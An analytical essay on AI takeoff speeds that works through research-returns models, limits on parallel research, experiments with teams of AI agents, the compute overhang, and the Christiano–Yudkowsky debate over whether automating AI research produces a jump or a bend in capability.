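Historical data often can't pin down λ, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. Suppose that the number of researchers in a field grows by 20% a year while its technology improves by a steady 40% a year (both continuously compounded). For the growth rate to stay constant, the gain from more researchers has to offset the growing difficulty exactly, so λ × 20% must equal β × 40%. The values λ = 0.3 and β = 0.15 satisfy this condition, and so do λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4. Both pairs fit the past equally well, but their predictions for a sudden 100-fold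 increase in the workforce differ tenfold, because the effect of a sudden increase depends on λ alone.

Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's published estimates for three subfields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, so researchers would help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. But compute was also growing rapidly in the years the data cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to software research may have come from the extra compute. The estimates also use the number of authors on published papers as a rough proxy for labour. A λ of 1.40 is therefore probably too high for a case in which the number of researchers grows but the stock of chips doesn't.

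Even a perfect estimate for human researchers might not apply to AI copies. As a human field expands, it tends to hire less able people and pay higher salaries, so doubling its budget buys less than twice the talent. In the data, this can look like duplicated work, but the millionth copy of an AI is as able as the first. But copies of today's AIs tend to think much more alike than human researchers do, so they are more likely to pursue the same idea at the same time. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI teams to be more diverse than human ones.

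### Why speed is worth more than numbers

In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher in October 2027, each thinking at 57 times human speed. Together, they do 1.6 million researcher-years of thinking in that month. They would likely make less progress than a small team that did the same number of researcher-years of thinking over a much longer period.

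The company has 3,300 times as many researchers as a team of 100 with the same ability who work at human speed. At λ = 0.5, the larger number makes research √3,300, or about 57, times as fast, which is about the same gain as from the 57-fold increase in each researcher's speed. Together, the two gains allow the company to do in a month what the team of 100 would do in about 270 years. The result would be about 54 years at λ = 0.3, 3,100 years at λ = 0.8, and almost 16,000 years if there were no loss from duplication. All these figures assume that experiments speed up as much as thought, but limited compute for experiments may prevent this.

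Speed escapes the duplication penalty because fast copies can still take each step in order. For *N* copies working at *s* times human speed, the pace is therefore proportional to:

N^λ × s

If a developer can run 1/*k* as many copies at *k* times the speed, the pace of progress is multiplied by k^(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, the 330,000 fast copies make progress 7.5 times as fast as 18.8 million copies at human speed, which would do the same total amount of thinking. The advantage is about 17-fold at λ = 0.3 and only about twofold at λ = 0.8. A lower λ means more duplication, which gives a developer a stronger reason to run fewer, faster copies, so a low λ reduces the benefit of automation less than the table suggests.

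In practice, running copies faster reduces the total number of tokens a cluster can generate. Suppose a cluster can run either a million copies at human speed or 5,000 at 50 times human speed, which would generate only a quarter as many tokens in total. At λ = 0.5, the fast copies would still make progress 3.5 times as fast as the million slow ones, but at λ = 0.8 their progress would be about 30% slower.

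The distinction also matters when AI assists human researchers. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI does all of it, the same researchers can finish twice as many projects one after another. A model that treats this as a doubling of *L* would predict only 1.4 times the pace at λ = 0.5, even though nobody has joined the team who could duplicate others' work.

### Treating better researchers as more researchers

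The formula includes the number of researchers but not their quality, so modellers usually convert a gain in quality into an equivalent gain in number. Davidson does this in the model behind Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by chaining together many small improvements.

Davidson illustrates the method by supposing that raising every human researcher's ability by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) helps as much as tripling their number, and that tripling their number speeds up progress 1.5-fold. These figures imply a λ of about 0.37. If each further standard deviation brings another 1.5-fold speed-up, as the model assumes, a tenfold speed-up takes about 5.7 standard deviations. The model represents this as roughly 500 times as many researchers.

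Critics object that no number of average researchers can do the work of an exceptional one. Some problems may require one person to hold a very complicated idea in mind, and a crowd of average researchers could only search for the answer by trial and error. An AI might also have read far more than any person and could connect facts that no human team would. Improvements that people can barely achieve might then be easy for it, so past data on how quickly ideas became harder to find would be of little use in predicting its first year of research.

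Davidson grants that perhaps no number of average researchers could match a genius. The conversion relies on the weaker assumptions that a slightly better researcher is worth some number of slightly worse ones, and that later improvements in quality help as much as the first. The "500 times as many researchers" don't have to exist. Davidson also accepts that a constant λ is unrealistic for huge numbers of literal copies, but considers it reasonable when most of the increase represents higher quality, which may keep helping. He hopes the two simplifications roughly cancel out.

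This answers the claim that the conversion is incoherent, but leaves open how much each step would speed up research. Davidson's central assumption was that ten times the effective training compute would produce AI researchers who make progress four times as fast. He got a factor of only 2.2 when he instead combined a survey of researchers at AI laboratories with an estimate of the compute needed to get from a weaker to a stronger expert. These figures imply that each doubling of effective training compute makes progress 1.5 or 1.3 times as fast, respectively. Doubling the number of copies makes it 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.5, so better copies would help more under the first estimate and more copies would help more under the second.

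Steps in ability above the human range could also be worth more than steps within it. In principle, one could look for signs of this by checking whether the best researcher outproduces the tenth-best by more than their difference in ability would suggest. Chan and colleagues make the simpler assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable". They note that if mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, gains in capability would add more to research than this assumption implies.

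### Trammell's limit on parallel work

If λ is constant, adding researchers always helps, however many there already are. Even at λ = 0.3, a large enough increase in researchers can produce any pace of progress. Trammell argued in July 2026 that this can't be true of real research.

Doubling all the workers, machines and land used to make goods should at least double output, because the same production can happen twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double progress, because a second copy of a paper describing the same algorithm adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

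Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't double it within ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding an improvement, installing it and testing it. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology", and includes Anthropic's work on coordinating teams of AI agents. The amount of research that has an effect is then limited by the supply of researchers or by the technology for using them in parallel, whichever is scarcer. A simple way to add this to the standard formula is:

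pace = δ × (the smaller of *L* and *P*)^λ ÷ A^β

Here *P* is the number of researchers that current methods can usefully employ at once. If *P* is 100,000 and a developer goes from 1,000 researchers to a million, the standard formula with λ = 0.5 predicts that research will be 32 times as fast. With the limit, it will be only 10 times as fast, and another million copies would add nothing until *P* rises.

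Two features of AI research keep *P* finite. First, training runs and experiments are sequential. A developer can't avoid this by trying everything at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Second, researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and choose among promising directions. Better coordination methods would help, but researchers would have to invent those too.

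What happens after full automation therefore depends on how fast *P* grows. Imagine a period of progress that makes further improvements twice as hard to find, so that it takes twice as many researchers to keep up the old pace. Over the same period, better software allows the developer to run four times as many copies. For simplicity, let λ be 1 and let the workforce start exactly at the limit. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

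1. *P* grows at least as fast as the workforce. Here it rises fourfold or more, all the copies are useful and the pace doubles. If the standard model predicts an explosion, it still happens at the predicted speed.
2. *P* grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, and so outruns the growing difficulty of research. If it triples, the pace rises by half. The explosion still happens, but more slowly.
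3. *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. If it doubles, the gain exactly offsets the added difficulty. Automation may have raised the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has mostly kept up with the supply of researchers in the past, which would explain why economists could leave it out of their models. Chan and colleagues make the related point that economists have checked the standard models against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion. But past data that show no limit don't show where the limit lies, and Trammell has no estimate of *P* for AI research.

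The change from human to AI researchers could itself greatly raise *P*. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Automation could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on *P*. For instance, it could make each copy more intelligent, and AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies. Trammell's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that rely on ever more copies of roughly the same ability, and weaker against those that expect most of the acceleration to come from better copies.

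### Experiments with larger teams of agents

Trammell proposes testing how much parallel work AI research can absorb by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Trammell's technical paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying past improvements to small language models to learn whether people could have found them simultaneously or only one after another.

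Comparing teams by their scores at the end mixes up two effects. The larger team has usually got further and is working on harder improvements, so a small gain could reflect either duplication or growing difficulty. Comparing the time that each team takes to reach the *same* score largely avoids this. If the standard formula holds and team sizes stay constant, this time is proportional to 1 ÷ L^λ, whatever the value of β. That gives an estimate of the duplication exponent:

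λ = ln(ratio of times) ÷ ln(ratio of team sizes)

The largest teams of agents so far worked on software. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours without internet access, and scored them by the share of tests the new program passed. All teams used the same AI model, and the agents chose their own tasks and coordinated through messages and shared notes. On the benchmark's five hardest programs, the average score rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, 1,024 agents scored 55.1%, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 33.9% for one.

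The pandoc runs can also be compared by how long each team took to pass 30% of the tests. A team of 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute reading, a team of 32 by 60 minutes and a team of 8 by 90 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents therefore took a third of the time, which gives λ = ln 3 ÷ ln 16, or about 0.4. This is rough because the teams might have reached 30% some time before each reading. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours but above it when it finished after six, which implies a λ of about 0.3 to 0.5 if the 128 agents took the full 30 minutes. Rebuilding a program is probably easier to divide than research, because it has many separate features and the agents can observe how the finished version behaves.

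In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar figure on a wider range of work. They trained a language model to work in teams of a lead agent and up to eight specialists. Across 12 benchmarks, these teams scored about the same on average as one agent producing the same number of tokens, in roughly a third of the time, which implies a λ of 0.5 for nine agents. Eight agents working independently, with the best answer chosen at the end, took nearly twice as long as a team to reach similar scores, which implies a λ of only about 0.2. All these times are calculated rather than measured.

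Better coordination can therefore raise λ, as Trammell's argument requires for larger workforces to remain useful. Such coordination seems to require training. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same team structure, each did worse than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Even the trained teams gained nothing on coding benchmarks, and on one set of long tasks they initially fell behind a single agent while they planned and assigned roles.

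Machine-learning tasks are closer to AI research, and their results are less regular. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran teams of one, two, four and eight agents for 72 hours on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive models. Each team's score is its percentile among the human entrants, with a standard error of almost 4 points.

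| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight agents did better in three hours than one agent did in 24, so they were more than eight times as fast and λ appears to be above 1. But going from four agents to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours. If eight agents had worked twice as fast as four, they would have reached in 24 hours what four reached in 48, presumably between 71.2 and 76.5, and they reached 71.8. The standard error is too large to rule out a real gain, but a single value of λ fits these results poorly.

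In one comparison, having more agents even helped more than having a faster one. Eight agents working for 18 hours scored 7.5 points higher than one agent working for 144 hours, which takes the same number of GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a single agent gets stuck improving one kind of solution, while several agents maintain a variety. Eight agents lost this advantage when they couldn't see each other's solutions, and their score levelled off where the single agent's did.

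The *AIRA2* experiment can't isolate the effect of extra researchers, because each agent came with its own GPU, so the compute for experiments grew with the number of agents. The formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results fits closely, but it can't settle Trammell's question either. They chose a form in which the score approaches 100 as the number of agents grows, however little time the agents have, which assumes that parallel work has no limit.

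Other experiments show more directly how agents waste effort. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents translated a software library into low-level machine instructions and shared their notes. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents had each built the same two features. With the first feature, neither could yet see the other's attempt. With the second, one agent had announced its plan in a note, but the other would have had to reread the note to find out. The paper points out that agents can learn from shared records what others have finished, but not reliably what they are about to try.

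Sharing can even be harmful if it leads everyone in the same direction. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared teams of agents working on small GPU programs. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that ran 2% to 28% faster than those of independent agents, and 1% to 34% faster than those of agents that only shared. The second range reaches higher, so sharing without roles must have done worse than independent work on at least one task.

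Growing difficulty is easiest to see when the number of agents stays fixed. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave one agent 16 GPUs and had it improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours. The first 200 or so lowered the model's error score by 0.022, the next 220 by 0.004 and the 140 after that by 0.002. No other agent could duplicate its work, so the slowdown must have come from the problem or from the agent's approach to it. SkyPilot also reports a ninefold speed-up over a simulated single-GPU baseline, but that gain came from more experiments rather than more researchers.

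Some of the apparent difficulty can come from how an agent works. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with one on four tasks. The four agents did 21% better on a programming-contest problem, but no better on improving a small language model's training, the task closest to Trammell's proposal. On most of the tasks, their progress slowed sharply as their sessions grew longer. On the one task where they kept improving, a team whose agents periodically discarded their session history still finished 15% ahead. If starting afresh leads to better solutions, part of the earlier slowdown came from the agents' accumulated history rather than a shortage of ideas. An estimate of β from a single long run would not separate these two causes.

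These teams are also tiny compared with the workforces in takeoff forecasts. Extending the pandoc estimate from 128 agents to a million would mean assuming that λ stays the same across another factor of almost 8,000. Zarov and colleagues report that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. This shows that thousands of agents can work on a single problem, but to estimate λ at that scale, OpenAI would also need to know how long 1,000 agents would have taken.

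## Whether the first mass of copies causes a jump or a bend

A developer who has just trained the first AI able to do research already owns enough chips to run many copies of it. Forecasters call this a compute overhang, or hardware overhang. The research workforce could therefore grow a hundredfold in the week after training ends, which is one of the main reasons to expect a discontinuous takeoff.

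Astral Codex Ten quotes Davidson's rough calculation of how much research an overhang could release. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AGI arrives. If training the AGI takes 10³² FLOP of effective compute over four months, and each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a tenth of the chips can run about 100 million copies. They would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

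This assumes that the copies never duplicate each other's work. Two million people could also do 4 million researcher-years of work in two years. The copies outnumber those people 50 to 1, so at λ = 0.5 they would work about seven times as fast and double the software's efficiency in three and a half months.

### A step in labour gives a bend in capability

Even an overnight rise in the number of researchers doesn't make capability jump, because the new researchers have not yet discovered anything. In the research formula, the workforce *L* affects only the rate at which the technology *A* improves. If *L* rises suddenly from L₀ to L₁, that rate rises at once by a factor of (L₁/L₀)^λ. But *A* has the same value just after the change as just before it. Over a short time Δt, it rises by approximately:

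(L₁/L₀)^λ × old rate × Δt

As Δt shrinks towards zero, so does the rise in *A*, however many copies there are. The curve gets steeper but doesn't break.

Suppose a laboratory goes from 4,000 human researchers to 400,000 researcher-equivalents. At λ = 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of √100, or 10. If research doesn't get harder, the laboratory then makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in five years. An index that used to rise by 15 points a year would rise by 75 points in six months instead of 7.5.

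The table compares this bend with a jump of 67.5 points followed by progress at the old rate. Both reach the same score after six months.

| Time since the change | Rise on the old trend | Rise after the bend | Rise after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.3 | 2.9 | 67.8 |
| 1 month | 1.25 | 12.5 | 68.75 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 75 | 75 |

Someone who sees new models only twice a year can't tell a jump from a bend. AI Impacts' measure would count both as a jump worth 4.5 years of earlier progress. The laboratory's staff could tell them apart within a week by testing unreleased versions. Public release dates are therefore poor evidence about the shape of a takeoff.

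The estimate of five years of progress in six months is too high if research gets harder along the way. Suppose software efficiency had been tripling every year and β = 1. A constant workforce of 400,000 would then raise efficiency 6.5-fold in six months, which is about 1.7 years of progress at the old rate. By then, efficiency would be growing only 1.5 times as fast as before the change.

A compute overhang can still cause a jump in two ways. First, the total work a developer can do jumps with the number of copies. If it used 400,000 copies to search for security flaws in other people's software, its capacity to find them would rise overnight, even though no single copy had improved. Second, the developer could use the spare chips to let each copy think for longer. If that let the AI solve problems it couldn't solve before, its capability would jump within hours. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*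 allows for both, since it counts an overhang as a cause of discontinuity if the first human-level AI can quickly scale up in quality or quantity.

### Partial automation smooths the step

The main reply is that the workforce won't go from 4,000 to 400,000 in a week, because weaker AI systems will already be doing part of the research. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build it first. He also expects a slightly worse AI to have almost as large an effect. On this view, people will be contributing only modestly by the time AI fully replaces them, so replacing them won't remove a sharp bottleneck.

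The size of the remaining bend depends on how much of the work AI already does. The table assumes that AI does its share almost instantly, that researchers spend the time they save on the rest of the work, and that full automation makes research ten times as fast as it was without AI.

| Share of researchers' work that AI already does | Pace just before full automation | Speed-up still to come |
|---|---|---|
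| None | 1× | 10× |
| 50% | 2× | 5× |
| 80% | 5× | 2× |
| 90% | 10× | None |

Davidson's model smooths the step in a similar way. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. He estimates what AI can do between these two points by interpolating. If the interpolation is even on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 20 percentage points. Open Philanthropy explains that AGI in his framework comes from improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm.

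Partial automation also makes the acceleration begin sooner. Suppose that full automation is six years away at the old pace of research, and that AI gradually speeds up research until it is ten times as fast at full automation. If each equal gain in capability multiplies the pace by the same factor, the pace reaches twice the old pace after 16 months, four times after 23 months and eight times after 27 months. Full automation arrives after 28 months instead of 72. The pace rises without a sudden bend, but someone who waited for it to double would have only about a year's warning of full automation.

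This example assumes that full automation takes the same amount of research whether the path is gradual or sudden, which is disputed. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means an earlier impact on the world. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to take longer to reach. On their view, AI would have a large impact further ahead of superintelligence, but at a later date.

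Christiano also expects a bend, a "somewhat rapid change in derivative" around the time when AI contributes as much as people do. If people contribute a steady 100 units of research output a year, while AI contributes 25 and doubles every year, total output grows by 20%, 33%, 50% and 67% in successive years. The growth rate rises quickly even though human output stays flat and AI output keeps doubling at the same pace.

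The speed of takeoff depends on how quickly AI's contribution is doubling when it overtakes people's. Christiano suggests a doubling time of about a year, because he expects AI to overtake people when it improves at roughly the pace they can manage. He sees no reason to expect AI to stay behind people until it can double its capability in ten seconds.

### One missing ability could hold back the rest

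Yudkowsky argues that a slightly worse AI design can have a much smaller effect. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. He points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in Go performance. He also notes that chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees cannot get even part of the way to the Moon.

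He also compares AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases on average. If the average is 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, and if it is 1.001, the population grows by about the same factor. A small change in the design can therefore greatly change the outcome. But neutrons multiply in a fraction of a second, whereas a new generation of AI might take months, so passing such a threshold need not cause a jump.

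Suppose an AI can write code and run experiments but can't tell a real improvement from a fluke. If a person has to check every result before the next step, the number of useful copies depends on how many people are available to check, and adding a million more copies achieves little. If the next model can check its own results, all the copies that the chips can run become useful in the same week, and the laboratory goes almost directly from the first row of the table to full automation.

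*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this a case of "missing gears". Its example is whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a person's brain, where 99% of the technology would presumably give far less than 99% of the ability. If there are no missing gears, the size of the last step depends on how many breakthroughs remain. The last of three breakthroughs could make a large difference, while the last of 100 would probably make a small one.

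Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as possible. If one missing ability would make existing models far more valuable, developers have a strong reason to work on it early. He also thinks sudden improvements are easier in neglected areas than in well-funded ones. Go programs could improve quickly when DeepMind put a large team on a problem that had received little money, but he expects AGI to come from an industry that has invested trillions of dollars.

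This reply is stronger for abilities that developers can train gradually than for those that depend on an unknown idea, because money can't guarantee that somebody finds the idea early. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third. In the debate, he called one very likely if people at first can't or won't use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capability, and then change their minds. If a laboratory banned AI from its research for security reasons and lifted the ban two years later, it would get two years' worth of delayed speed-up at once.

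### What would distinguish the two views

Christiano predicts a period in which AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, even accounting for the usual delays. The pace might double again after six months, and again three months later. He accepts that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept the field from ever reaching the first doubling. He also expects enormous spending before the most dramatic changes, including hundreds of billions of dollars spent by a single company on automating AI research.

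Yudkowsky's view doesn't require a doubling of this kind. He expects the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, and perhaps only a month or even an hour newer than its less capable predecessor. World output might stay on trend until the end, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier AI from transforming the economy.

Several doublings in the overall pace of AI research before full automation would support Christiano. If AI does most research tasks but barely speeds up the field until a single new model speeds it up tenfold, that would support Yudkowsky. Coding tools have become far more useful since 2021, but this is weaker evidence because both men expected improvement. Christiano said that year that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, was not yet useful and predicted that such tools would improve gradually, while Yudkowsky expected a series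 of jumps.

Evidence of partial automation will therefore do little to settle whether the copies cause a jump or a bend unless it shows how much faster the whole research process has become. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of progress would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or how much the output from a fixed amount of resources improves.

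Christiano's prediction about the economy could fail even if his account of AI research is right. World output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. If regulation held growth far below that while AI gradually took over research, output would not double in four years, but the research workforce would still not jump suddenly.

### The slow-corporation comparison

The tenfold bend in the earlier example comes only from the number of researchers, not from their speed, their ability or a shortage of compute. To estimate the combined effect, Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies. Each uses as much compute in total as 10 million H100 chips provide in a year.

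| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at the median for a leading AI company | The usual mix after rapid hiring | All among the best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. The comparison ignores any advantage from being able to run an experiment for decades.

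Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped, but AutomatedCorp would be little faster than NormalCorp, needs to explain why extra labour stops helping at just the level that present-day companies have.

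The two changes differ in the number of staff, which rises 50-fold in one case and fivefold in the other. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for more duplicated work in larger companies. They roughly correspond to λ = 0.7 up to 4,000 researchers and λ = 0.3 above that, so each increase in staff makes research about three times as fast. Multiplying by the 50-fold difference in speed gives about 150, before counting any difference in ability. A best guess of 20 therefore assumes that limited compute removes most of the benefit.

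A possible objection is that compute might limit AutomatedCorp far more than a shortage of labour limits SlowCorp. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but 100 times the water hardly helps without more land. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the compute used for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without labour becoming a hard limit.

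In the discussion below *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader replied that the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. The number of such experiments has not grown ten-million-fold, because the largest runs have grown too. Methods that help small models can also fail in large ones. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. A final training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP might use 1,000 times less compute, which he equates to losing slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress. He also noted that some methods developed on much smaller models, such as the transformer architecture, are still in use.

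Another reader argued that SlowCorp is a misleading comparison. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but can't complete an ordinary large training run in a week. It would do badly at first because its methods were developed for companies with far more labour per chip. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated more of its experiments and designed its training runs to finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much.

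This objection weakens the tenfold guess, because part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from a sudden change it can't adapt to, while AutomatedCorp would have much more working time to adjust. A third reader expected a tenfold speed-up for AutomatedCorp instead of 20-fold, because many research groups might find the same ideas. Greenblatt replied that even at λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers helps about as much as having researchers who work five times as fast, and AutomatedCorp would still have its separate 50-fold gain in speed.

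The comparison is therefore more useful for exposing inconsistent intuitions than for measuring the speed-up. Greenblatt and Lifland agree that experiments that vary the amount of labour could provide better evidence. They think that if AI researchers made AI research more than 20 times as fast, the following year would probably bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress, even if further improvements quickly became harder to find. They don't expect a 20-fold speed-up to produce 20 years' worth of progress in the first year.

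### More copies or more intelligent copies first

A developer can start more copies within days, while building a more intelligent AI usually requires new ideas, experiments and another training run. So if there is a large compute overhang, takeoff is likely to begin with more copies. Those copies can then help develop a more intelligent successor.

The order could be different if the first AI researchers need so much inference compute that fewer can run, and more slowly. Greenblatt and Lifland consider this plausible, though they expect both number and speed to increase quickly. Until then, the AI's ability might contribute more to research than the number of copies, and the workforce would grow over months instead of a week.

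Yudkowsky describes a takeoff driven by intelligence. In his example, a developer assembles the parts of a general intelligence, makes it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, and runs some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. The system then has more effective brainpower than its designers and can design a better successor. If the larger system is far more intelligent than the original, capability could jump, because the improvement doesn't have to accumulate from the work of many copies.

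The shift from quantity to quality has a loose analogy in human history. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil explain the beginning of modern economic growth partly by technological change that eventually made educating children more worthwhile for families than having more of them. The first additional AI copies might similarly be worth more than an improvement in their quality. But at λ = 0.5, one more copy adds only a tenth as much to the pace of research when there are 400,000 copies as when there are 4,000. The more copies a laboratory has, the more it gains by using chips to train better copies instead of running more.

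In a quantity-first takeoff, the number of research projects inside a laboratory would rise sharply while its best model's scores at first stayed on trend. In an intelligence-first takeoff, the scores would rise sharply while few copies were running. A quantity-first takeoff could still produce a jump later, when the first successor arrived. If training that successor took three months, the copies would have those months to improve the methods for the model after it.

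## When AI researchers improve the software that runs them

When AI researchers make their own software more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

The research formula can represent both. Suppose that AI does all of the research and that the stock of chips running AI researchers, *C*, stays fixed. If *A* measures how many researcher-equivalents each unit of compute can run, the workforce is:

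L = C × A

Substituting this for *L* in dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β) gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Since δ and *C* are constant, only the last factor can change. If λ is greater than β, every rise in *A* raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down, and if the two are equal, *A* grows exponentially at a constant rate. Progress therefore accelerates when the returns to software research, r = λ ÷ β, are above 1. Extra chips don't change this threshold, but they do speed up progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of chips makes progress 1.5 times as fast, whether growth is accelerating or slowing down.

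Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on *A* in the formula for dA/dt. This exponent also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the two definitions of *r* can give different values. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, λ ÷ β is 1.2 and 1 + λ − β is 1.1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition for acceleration with a hypothetical AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the number of papers needed grows by half with each doubling, the next doubling takes three papers, which the two AIs finish in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last, and all the doublings together take eight months. If the number of papers triples each time instead,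 the second doubling takes three months and the third takes four and a half. Eth and Davidson call this slowdown a "fizzle". The loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce doubles each time.

### Two worked cases

In that example, researchers never duplicate each other's work. With duplication, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that β = 0.5 and that the first doubling takes three months.

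| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | The same | 7% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 3 months | 5.6 months |
| Time to a 1,000-fold improvement | 22 months | 30 months | 42 months |
| Time to a million-fold improvement | 34 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time to a billion-fold improvement | 39 months | 7.5 years | 24 years |

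At λ = 0.6, every ten doublings take half as long as the previous ten. The total time for all the doublings is 3 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 45 months, at which point efficiency in the model is infinite. Real software would reach some limit first. At λ = 0.4, every ten doublings take twice as long as the previous ten, and the total has no upper bound.

The two cases look similar at first. After one year, efficiency has risen 23-fold at λ = 0.6 and 12-fold at λ = 0.4. Progress can therefore be very fast for a year even when the loop is fading. Eth and Davidson calculate that if *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They very roughly compare this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also depends on more and better chips.

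### Estimating r from past research

Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI does any of the research, if they assume that the same exponents apply to human researchers. When the research workforce and the technology both grow at steady rates:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Equivalently, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If a field's workforce grows by 20% a year and its technology improves by 40% a year, *r* is 2. We can't estimate λ and β separately from steady growth, but the threshold depends only on their ratio.

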